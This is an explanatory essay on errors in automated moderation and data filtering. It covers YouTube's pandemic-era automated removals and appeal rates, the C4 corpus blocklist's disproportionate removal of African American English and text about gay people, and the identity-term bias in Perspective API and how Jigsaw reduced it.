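An exception works only if someone weighs the context, and in the spring of 2020 YouTube had far fewer people to do that because the pandemic had sent its reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. The company could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online. Or it could let software remove more videos without review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. YouTube chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy, particularly on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

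YouTube's enforcement reports give these figures for the two quarters:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The first-quarter total is uncertain. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) gives 6.1 million, while TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. YouTube's statement that removals "more than" doubled fits only the lower number.

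Uploaders contested about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often, which suggests that a larger share of the removals were wrong. The number of wrong removals is unknown. It was about 161,000 if the only mistakes were those YouTube reversed, and about 5.7 million if uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones. The true number is probably well below the higher figure, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes for removals that no person had reviewed, so some uploaders had less reason to appeal.

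The company also says that its reviewers normally clear "millions of videos" flagged by software each quarter. Even if that means only two million, compared with roughly six million removed, about a quarter of the flags were wrong. A platform that loses its reviewers has to raise its thresholds or delete many of those videos too.

According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), software first detected 95% of the videos removed that spring, though a person may have decided to remove some of them. MyJoyOnline (2020) reports that the "harmful or dangerous" category made up 1.8% of removals, or about 205,000 videos. That category covers dangerous dares and bomb-making as well as hacking instructions, and the published breakdown does not count hacking separately, so it cannot be used to work out how many security teachers' videos were removed.

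By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". For one quarter published by early 2025, Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9,456,987 removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. Only 15% of appeals succeeded, a much lower rate than in 2020, which suggests that removals had become more accurate. But uploaders were also appealing a larger share of removals, 5%, so more weak appeals may explain part of the drop.

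### The Windows 11 tutorials

In October 2025, YouTube applied the same policy to Windows tutorials. It removed two videos by the channel CyberCPU Tech about getting around the account and hardware requirements for installing Windows 11, according to PC Gamer's *A YouTuber claims they've had two Windows 11 local account and hardware*. It's FOSS's *YouTube Goes Bonkers, Removes Windows 11 Bypass Tutorials* quotes YouTube as saying it removed one of them for "encouraging dangerous or illegal activities that risk serious physical harm or death".

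Installing Windows with a local account does not put anyone's life at risk. The phrase comes from the opening sentence of the whole policy, which also covers things unrelated to physical harm, such as phishing and using software without paying, so it did not tell the creator which clause the video had supposedly broken. The reviewer or the moderation software may have mistaken a way around Microsoft's requirements for a way around payment or security, but YouTube has not confirmed this.

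YouTube rejected some creators' appeals in under a minute. It later reinstated videos and denied that automation was responsible for the removals or the appeal decisions, according to an It's FOSS column that draws on reporting by Ars Technica. Low End Mac's *YouTube restores CyberCPU Tech's videos but not for Greg Hrutkay or Britec09* (2025) reported that two other creators were still waiting after YouTube restored CyberCPU Tech's videos. The speed of the rejections makes the denial hard to believe, though a hurried person can also reject an appeal without watching the video. If the denial is true, the reviewers or their guidelines were at fault, and a better classifier would not have helped.

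Outsiders still cannot tell whether a person or an automated system made a given decision. In November 2026 YouTube flagged a security channel's link to the Firefox homepage under its separate spam rule and told the channel that a team had reviewed its content. TechSpot's *YouTube flagged a six-year-old video as spam for linking to Firefox's homepage* (2026) described the flag as appearing automated.

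### Lessons that nobody uploads

A first violation on YouTube usually brings only a warning, but three strikes within 90 days can end a channel. YouTube tells uploaders, "If you think that your content might violate this policy, don't post it." A teacher who makes a living from a channel has good reason to follow this advice, and the figures for removals and appeals don't include lessons that were never uploaded.

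The clearest account of such self-censorship comes from Jonathan Boring, who posted educational hacking videos on TikTok. He explained in Vice's *TikTok Is Removing Educational Hacking Videos* that he had to avoid the words "hack", "hacking" and "hacker". He also shortened the name of the HackRF Portapack H2, an add-on for a software-defined radio, to "Portapack H2" because he believed the full name alone got videos removed. TikTok often restored his videos, but an appeal could take more than 48 hours. Boring inferred TikTok's rule from the removals and may have been wrong about their cause. If he was right, TikTok was using a product name as a proxy for crime, and criminals could avoid removal by shortening the name as he did.

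Others tried to state their purpose more clearly, without success. In *The hacking video YouTube doesn't want you to see*, Cybr, a small security-training channel, describes losing a video even though it believed it could not have made its harmless intent any plainer. It complained that channels with more than 50,000 subscribers were posting similar material undisturbed. One channel's experience cannot show whether this was favouritism or chance.

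MalwareTech worried about where beginners would go instead, and visited an English-language hacking forum, open to anyone, where users defended selling malware and recommended ransomware as a way to make money. On YouTube, MalwareTech argued, professionals could steer the same teenagers towards lawful jobs. This is plausible, but a visit to one forum shows only that the alternative exists, not that YouTube's rule sends people there. A ban might equally put off casually curious people who would never look for a forum. The harm to honest learners is easier to see. Sean Wright, another researcher O'Flaherty interviewed, pointed out that free videos help people who could not otherwise afford the training to enter the profession.

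## The C4 word list that removed African American English and text about gay people

A TikTok creator who suspects that the word "hack" gets videos removed can stop saying it, but people who write web pages can rarely adapt this way because few know that AI developers filter training text by the words it contains. In 2019 a team at Google built the pretraining corpus C4 from web pages and removed every page that contained any of about 400 listed words.

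*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. The team started from the April 2019 pages of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Most of that text was gibberish, menus, error messages or duplicates, so they cleaned it with simple rules. They kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar mark, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped pages with a curly bracket, a sign of computer code, and pages that a language detector was less than 99% sure were in English. Finally, they dropped any page with a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

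The word rule removed any page containing a listed word, regardless of how often the word appeared, what the sentence meant or how long the page was. The written policy behind it was little more than a remark that offensive language was unlikely to help with the tasks the team had in mind. No one reviewed the removals, and there was no appeals process.

Google used C4 to train its T5 language model and later the much larger Switch Transformer, according to Dodge, Sap and colleagues in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). C4 also supplied 12.5% of the training text for Google's LaMDA model, according to Orr in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023).

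### A list made for search suggestions

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company. Its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that the company used the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations. For each word, its staff asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They called the answer subjective and the list their best guess.

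"Sex" is a sensible entry on a list that filters search suggestions, because a customer who isn't offered "sex education" can still type the phrase and find the pictures. When Google's team applied the same entry to web pages, they removed every page containing the word from the corpus, along with any text on it that had nothing to do with sex.

Orr interviewed one of C4's creators in 2022 about why the team had borrowed the list. None of the nine engineers on the project was responsible for the dataset, and none felt able to define good web content. Google would not have let them publish their own exclusion list. The creator called the public list "the best bad option" and the filtering "bone-headed", and described the loss of text by and about marginalised people as "somewhat expected but not intended". This is one person's recollection, three years later, but it fits the published method.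 The engineers hoped a borrowed list would keep their own opinions out of the corpus, but they were relying on judgments Shutterstock had made for a different purpose.

### What was on the removed pages

Google released the code for making C4 but not the corpus itself, and running the code cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues ran it and published the results, including a version made with every rule except the word list. Comparing this version with the standard one let them study exactly what the list alone had removed.

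*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 documents that the word list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, religion, gaming, infant care, law and politics.

The list's precision can't be worked out from the 31% figure, because Google also wanted to exclude hateful text. Some of the remaining clusters consisted of hate speech, but the paper gives no figure for them. Clusters are also a rough measure, because a largely sexual one may include a page of sex education. Even so, the list removed enough pages about infant care to form a cluster, which is a serious false positive problem for a filter meant to catch offensive language.

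Dodge and colleagues then searched for 22 sets of words that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and found that words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. They read random samples of 50 removed documents and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. If they read 50 for each word, those percentages represent 11 and 18 documents, and the true shares could plausibly be 13 to 35% for "lesbian" and 24 to 50% for "gay".

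Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch. But several of the harmless ones were about same-sex marriage or dating, probably because "sex" is on the list. The phrase "same-sex marriage" alone may have been enough to get a page deleted.

The list also affected how T5 processes text. A language model splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and Google's team derived T5's English vocabulary from the filtered corpus. That corpus lacked the word "sex", so T5 has no piece for it and splits it into "s" and "ex".

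Some words on the list still appear in C4. Orr cites a Washington Post analysis that found one of them, "swastika", more than 72,000 times. Shutterstock invited people to add words, so someone may have added this one after Google used the list. If it was already on the list, the filter failed to remove it.

### Why long pages suffered most

The table compares the published sizes of the two versions, which add information that the clusters don't provide. Tokens here are words and punctuation marks, and the last row and column are calculated from the other figures.

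| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| C4 with the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the list | 30 million (8%) | 42 billion (21%) | about 1,400 |

The list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the documents it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept.

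A one-word rule is bound to be hard on long documents. Suppose that each word on a page has a small chance p of being on the list. The chance that a given word is *not* on the list is 1 − p, and the chance that none of the page's n words is on it is (1 − p)^n. The page's chance of removal is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one word in 10,000 is on the list, the formula gives these results:

| Length of page | Chance of removal |
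|---|---|
| 400 words | 4% |
| 1,400 words | 13% |
| 10,000 words | 63% |
| 80,000 words | more than 99.9% |

All four texts use listed words at the same rate, but the last, which is as long as a novel, has almost no chance of passing the filter. The filter can remove a long court judgment because it quotes a witness using a listed word once.

The formula treats listed words as randomly scattered, but a pornographic page may have dozens while most other pages have none. The risk of removal therefore probably rises less steeply with length than the table suggests. The removed pages may also have been longer for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the totals cannot separate these causes. Still, a rule that removes a page for a single listed word is bound to penalize long pages to some extent. A blocklist of biological terms that worked this way would penalize research papers, which are long.

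### African American English

Dodge and colleagues also asked whose English the list had removed. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. To identify it, the team used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. The model had learned which words are associated with which racial and ethnic groups by combining the tweets' locations with US census data. It estimates the probability that a document belongs to each of four varieties of English, and the team assigned each document to the most likely one.

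| Variety assigned by the model | Share of documents removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

This is partly because the list applies regardless of who is speaking. It includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and that people find less offensive when a Black person says it.

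*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model trained on tweets recognises AAE, which the paper calls African American Language, in the web pages of C4. Three annotators who speak AAE natively and have studied linguistics or computational linguistics judged 1,054 texts that the model had classed as AAE. They found features of AAE in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more, so the model was least reliable at its highest probabilities. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

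So most of the documents behind the 42% figure were probably not in AAE, but there is little doubt that the list removed AAE disproportionately. The annotators found real AAE more often among the removed texts than among the kept ones, which implies that the list removed real AAE at a higher rate than it removed documents the model had classed as AAE. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 such documents without the list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%, compared with 8% for C4 as a whole. The exact rate for real AAE remains unknown.

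The list also changed which features of AAE remained. In the version of C4 made without the list, the grammatical feature that Deas and colleagues detected most often was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running". That feature was much rarer in the filtered version.

The roughly 166,000 documents that Deas and colleagues found missing are only about half a percent of everything the list removed. The list is not the main reason that C4 contains so little AAE, because documents classed as AAE would have made up only 0.11% of the corpus without it, compared with less than 0.08% with it.

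The list also missed a good deal of offensive text. The annotators judged 29% of the AAE texts still in the filtered corpus inappropriate for a language model to produce, though this figure is rough because they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The filter removed any page that contained a listed word spelled in full, but many of these texts stayed in with listed words that were misspelled or had asterisks in place of letters.

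### For and against word lists

The list took little computing power to run, and it did remove offensive material from C4. Deas and colleagues found inappropriate and stereotyped texts more often among the removed pages than among the kept ones.

Because Google had published the rule and the code, outsiders could also rebuild the corpus without the list and measure the harm it did. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-4o's training data.

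There is less evidence that the list made T5 a better model. Raffel and colleagues trained a version on unfiltered text, and it did worse on every task, scoring 68.0 instead of 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. But they had switched off all the cleaning rules at once, including the removal of duplicates, so the word list may have contributed nothing. More recently, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested models on more loosely filtered web text and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient". If that holds generally, developers have less reason to accept many wrong removals to improve performance, though they may still want to keep obscenity out of what their models write.

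Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to filter web corpora. They argue that a word's offensiveness depends on who says it and in what setting, and that people can write hateful things without using any listed word. They also expect models trained on corpora filtered this way to perform poorly on text from and about minorities. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on C4 with and without the filter. C4 contains little AAE in either case, which suggests that the list accounts for only part of any such effect.

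The advice against filtering with word lists seems right where a single match deletes a page. A list that only selects pages for a closer look, as in EleutherAI's filter for hazardous biology, does less damage because a later check can still keep the page.

### Filters that judge quality

An alternative to a word list is a classifier that judges the whole page. OpenAI used one to select web text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. The classifier learns to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, and its score is the probability that a text belongs to the first group. Nobody labels any text as good or bad, so resemblance to those sources serves as a proxy for quality.

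They ran their copy on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher. Each effect was modest when the others were held constant. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The differences could still add up for a poor rural school, and its students would not know they were at a disadvantage.

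These differences might be defensible if the filter's scores matched some ordinary measure of quality, but Gururangan and colleagues tried several and found that they did not. News from unreliable outlets scored as well as news from reliable ones. Scores for essays from an English proficiency exam depended far more on the question the student had answered than on the examiner's mark. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored poorly.

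In student opinion pieces, doubling the length raised this filter's score by 9 percentage points. A developer who used the filter to replace a rule that removes any page containing a listed word would therefore penalise short pages instead of long ones.

Quality filters matter more than word lists because they remove much more. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared several filtering methods and found that the Shutterstock list removed between 1 and 4.2% of mentions of people, places and other named things in its samples. Filters that judged documents by their similarity to high-quality text removed between 11.2 and 44.6% of the content.

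Deas and colleagues extended the study of dialect to 12 corpora and 16 automated filters. Documents classed as AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the general-purpose corpora, and 0.0009% of one limited to educational text. The filters included language detectors, toxicity classifiers, which can inherit annotators' judgments of AAE, and language models told to rate quality. Given equal numbers of web documents classed as AAE and as White-aligned English, 13 of the 16 filters scored the AAE documents lower on average.

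This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the documents with the same tweet-trained model, at probabilities where the native speakers had found real AAE in fewer than a third of C4 texts. If many of the documents were lists of search terms, a quality filter was right to score them low. The White-aligned documents were also about 50% longer, which may have raised their scores on some filters. The researchers compared average scores, but the number of pages a developer would lose depends on the filter's threshold.

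Another test used transcripts of real conversations in AAE, along with tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations over both the tweets and the lyrics. But the test had no matching conversations in White-aligned English, so it cannot show whether the filters penalise the dialect itself. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online.

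### Word lists in current corpora

Word lists are still in use, but several recent corpora apply them differently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls dictionaries of toxic keywords a popular way to filter, though its example is C4. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb, a widely used corpus of 15 trillion tokens, blocks adult sites by their web addresses. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports testing C4's rules and keeping most of them, but the rules it names target curly brackets, placeholder text and other signs of junk, not bad words.

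*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and *FLUX* (2026) also report checking web addresses for banned words. *FLUX* sorts its words into three lists. One match from the strictest list is enough to reject a page, but the word counts only if hyphens or dots set it apart. Words on the second list don't have to be set apart, and the third list requires two matches. These distinctions matter because a rule that matched "sex" anywhere in an address would reject every address containing "Essex".

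Checking a page's address instead of its text largely removes the penalty on length, since a novel's address is no longer than a recipe's. It also spares pages that only quote a listed word. In *FLUX*, the strictest list removed 343 documents, or 0.01% of the tokens. But the check could still remove a sexual health clinic's pages if their address contains a listed word, and it will miss obscene pages whose addresses don't.

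Shutterstock's own list is also still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026), about a small German-language model for phones, reports applying the German and English versions to the text of each page. The filter removes a page only if the share of listed words exceeds a limit, so one swear word does not get a long page removed. For long documents, this is a clear improvement on C4's rule. It helps less with short ones, because a single listed word makes up 2% of a 50-word post. A reclaimed slur also counts towards the limit just as an insult does.

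## Perspective API and harmless sentences that name an identity

A trained classifier can use more context than a word list, but it can also learn something like a word list from its training examples. This happened to Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Early versions gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay".

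*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the Perspective project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign. Jigsaw concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Perspective was meant to help moderators sort comments and to warn people before they posted something offensive. Jigsaw advised against using it to remove comments automatically, because its models would always make some mistakes.

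Perspective API let the New York Times expand its reader comments tenfold, according to Roberts (2017) in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*. By 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day (VentureBeat, *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*).

### From crowd ratings to a score

Jigsaw developed its method with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) set out to find personal attacks among 63 million comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to one another. They first took a random sample of 37,611 comments, but only 0.9% were attacks, too few to train a good classifier. They therefore added 78,126 comments that users had made around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which raised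 the share in the combined set to 11.7%.

At least ten crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, rated each comment. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wulczyn and colleagues labeled each comment with the proportion of workers who saw an attack, so if seven of ten did, the label was 0.7. Classifiers trained on these proportions did better than those trained on the simpler majority verdict, even at predicting that verdict, probably because the proportions distinguished clear cases from doubtful ones.

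For toxicity, Jigsaw asked crowd workers to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Its software replaced each word with a long list of numbers, chosen so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. A neural network learned to predict the ratings from these numbers. It was given only the text of each comment, with no information about who had written it or what it was replying to.

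The score is meant to express how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw scaled the scores as if half of all comments were toxic. If the scores are accurate on that scale, a score of 0.87 corresponds to a probability of only about 37% on a forum where 8% of comments are toxic.

### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

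Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions for crowd workers were broader, covering comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition required both conditions, while the instructions required only one.

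"Happy birthday, you ugly old goat" is rude but unlikely to drive a friend away, so it is toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. The same is true of a polite but endless lecture on tax law that makes people leave the forum. The rule behind the labels was therefore broader than the published one from the start. The practical effect may have been small, since crowd workers in a hurry probably relied on their general sense of what "toxic" means.

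The second condition is also hard to judge from the text alone. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxic posts evidently keep some readers there longer.

### Harmless sentences with high scores

In 2017 Wired used Perspective to compare online commenters across the United States and named Vermont the most toxic state. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, tried some sentences and found that describing oneself as black or gay raised the toxicity score. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported her discovery and added more examples. Jigsaw later showed similar mistakes by a "naively trained model" in slides published by Data Council. In *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson,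 Prabhakaran and colleagues found the same problem with mentions of disabilities.

| Sentence | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| I am a gay black woman | 0.87 | Engadget |
| I am a black trans woman with HIV | 0.77 | Engadget |
| The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today | 0.82 | Jigsaw |
| A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam | 0.46 | Jigsaw |
| I am a person with mental illness | 0.62 | Hutchinson and colleagues |
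| I am a deaf person | 0.44 | Hutchinson and colleagues |
| I am a blind person | 0.39 | Hutchinson and colleagues |
| I am a person | 0.08 | Hutchinson and colleagues |
| I am a tall person | 0.03 | Hutchinson and colleagues |

Comparing the scores of sentences that differ in a single phrase shows how much that phrase affects the score. "Tall" and "deaf" are both ordinary descriptions of a person, so the 0.41 difference between their scores must come from the word itself.

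In a larger test, Hutchinson and colleagues took naturally occurring sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases, most of which refer to people with disabilities. Phrases that disability organisations recommend raised the toxicity score by 0.01 on average, and phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.06. These averages are much smaller than the differences in the table. They combine many types of disability, some with larger effects, and a longer sentence gives the classifier other words to score. The worst errors were probably in short statements about oneself.

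How much harm such a score does depends on how a website uses it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study by Jigsaw's own researchers, gives two examples. If a site removes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss any subject in which the word "gay" naturally comes up. But if moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than others.

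### Why "gay" raised the score

Jigsaw told Engadget that it expected false positives while the tool's machine learning improved. A person familiar with Jigsaw, speaking to Roberts, attributed them to the training data, where phrases like "gay black woman" tended to appear in comments that also contained swear words or other offensive language.

Dixon and colleagues published the numbers. They had trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training set, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

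P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%.

The 3% is a rounded figure, so the true answer could be anywhere from about 48 to 67%. The same calculation for other words gives:

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of its comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
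| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

By these figures, the training set had about 370 toxic comments containing "gay" and only about 270 harmless ones. A classifier that looked only for that word would therefore be right more often if it labelled those comments toxic. It could have learned to use the rest of the sentence, but it had few examples to learn from. The toxic share of comments containing "black" is close to the average of 9.6%, but the word is also the name of a colour, and harmless uses of that kind may hide a higher share among comments about Black people.

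The comments chosen for labeling included too few harmless ones about identity groups, but the labels themselves were not at fault. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had audited the labels before users found the problem, and a second audit confirmed that most of the training comments with identity terms were toxic.

The way Wulczyn and colleagues collected comments may have made this worse. Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, so they enriched their sample with attacks. The toxicity data, in which 9.6% of comments were toxic, probably came from a similarly enriched sample. If only 1% of the comments had been toxic, but the share of toxic comments containing "gay" and the share of harmless comments containing it had stayed the same, about 11% of the comments containing the word would have been toxic, instead of 58%. But the classifier would also have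 been trained on far fewer toxic comments, which is why researchers enrich their samples.

In this data, the word "gay" was evidence of toxicity, but only for a comment nobody had read. Anyone who reads "I am a gay man" can see that it isn't toxic, so the frequency of insults in other people's comments is no reason to raise the sentence's score.

### Why the test set did not reveal the fault

Jigsaw had tested its model on comments kept out of the training data, and the model did well. The usual measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, and random scores would give 0.5. AUC does not depend on a threshold.

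The classifier that Dixon and colleagues examined had an AUC of 0.960 on 31,866 test comments. At the frequencies above, about 159 of those comments contained "gay", and about 67 of the 159 were harmless. A program that flagged all 159 would wrongly flag those 67, or about 0.2% of the test set. If a classifier ranked the 67 above every toxic comment instead of below every one, its AUC would fall by only about 0.002.

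The test comments also came from the same source as the training comments, so they had the same skew. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) warns that models can do deceptively well on such test sets by learning simple decision rules. A larger test set of the same kind would not have helped much, because "gay" would have predicted toxicity there too.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues built a test in which identity words carried no information about toxicity. They wrote harmless sentence templates ("I am a [identity] person, ask me anything") and toxic ones ("I hate all [identity]"), then filled each with a wide range of identity terms to produce 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term appeared in the same templates, any difference in scores between terms had to come from the classifier.

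They then repaired the training data in four steps:

1. They listed 51 common identity terms and looked for those that were much more frequent in toxic comments than in comments overall.
2. They sorted the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.
3. For each of the worst-affected terms, they added harmless text containing it until the share of toxic comments at each length matched that of the whole dataset.
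4. They retrained the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

The additions came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 and found 99.5% harmless. The repair took 4,620 additions, equal to less than 4% of the original training set. By the arithmetic above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200.

Adding data can improve a classifier regardless of what the data contains, so the researchers also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen additions from Wikipedia articles. They trained each of the three versions ten times to account for random variation.

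They measured the remaining unevenness with the *false-positive equality difference*. FPR is the false-positive rate on all the template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate on the sentences containing the term t. The measure adds up the gaps over all terms:

false-positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

If the overall false-positive rate is 10%, a term with a rate of 40% adds 0.30 to the sum, and one with a rate of 5% adds 0.05. A sum of zero would mean the classifier made false positives equally often for every term. The false-negative version works the same way. Both need a threshold, which the researchers set where the false-positive and false-negative rates were equal on the ordinary test comments.

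| | Original | Random additions | Targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The targeted additions reduced the false-positive difference by 29% with almost no loss in overall performance. The random additions did not reduce it, so the improvement came from what the new examples contained. This is good evidence for the researchers' explanation of the fault.

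The published sums presumably combine all ten training runs, because no gap can be larger than 1 and the gaps for the 50 or so terms in the test could not add up to 74 for one classifier. If so, the average gap for a term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11. The measure covers only differences in false-positive rates between terms, so a classifier that flagged every harmless sentence would get a perfect score of zero.

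### What the repair left behind

About 71% of the measured unevenness remained after the repair, and the method may explain why. Wikipedia articles are more formal than comments, so a classifier trained on an encyclopedia entry about gay rights may learn that "gay" is harmless in formal prose but still treat it as a sign of toxicity in a chatty message. Balancing the data one word at a time also does little for combinations such as "gay black woman".

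The template test also covered only the terms that someone had thought to include. These included "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed" but none for mental illness, the condition with the highest score in the disability examples. Hutchinson and colleagues found the same kind of skew in a later set of online comments, where raters had labelled 21% of those mentioning mental illness as toxic, compared with about 8% overall. The comments mentioning mental illness often also discussed homelessness, guns or drugs. Rieder and Skop add that the test's list of terms left out markers of social class.

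Jigsaw used the same repair in the version of Perspective it released in August 2018. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compared this version with the first one. They wanted measures that did not depend on a threshold, because the choice of threshold can drastically change the results. Dixon and colleagues had already proposed one, but it proved unreliable when some groups' comments were more often toxic than others'. The new study replaced it with several measures that separate different kinds of error. For comments that mention a given group:

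- *Subgroup AUC* is the probability that a toxic comment mentioning the group outscores a harmless comment that also mentions it.
- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) is the probability that a toxic comment from the rest of the data outscores a harmless comment mentioning the group. A low value warns of false positives.
- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) is the probability that a toxic comment mentioning the group outscores a harmless comment from the rest. A low value warns of false negatives.
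- The *average equality gap* compares toxic comments only with other toxic ones, or harmless comments only with other harmless ones. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither group tends to score higher.

On template sentences, the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay", meaning that it nearly always scored a toxic sentence about gay people higher than a harmless one. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.57, so harmless sentences about gay people outscored toxic sentences about others 43% of the time. The classifier had raised the toxicity scores of all sentences about gay people, whether toxic or harmless.

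The next table gives the BPSN AUC as a percentage, and converts the equality gap for harmless sentences into a probability by adding 0.5.

| Word | Toxic sentence without the word outscores harmless one with it: first version | 2018 version | Harmless sentence with the word outscores harmless one without it: first version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 43% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
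| gay | 57% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 67% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 93% | 99% | 91% | 82% |

The penalty became smaller but did not disappear. In the 2018 version, a harmless sentence with "gay" still received a higher toxicity score than other harmless sentences 97% of the time. This may not matter if the threshold for removal is high enough that both sentences stay up, but a lower threshold would remove the sentence about gay people first. Jigsaw may also have made other changes between the two versions, so the repair may not account for all of the improvement.

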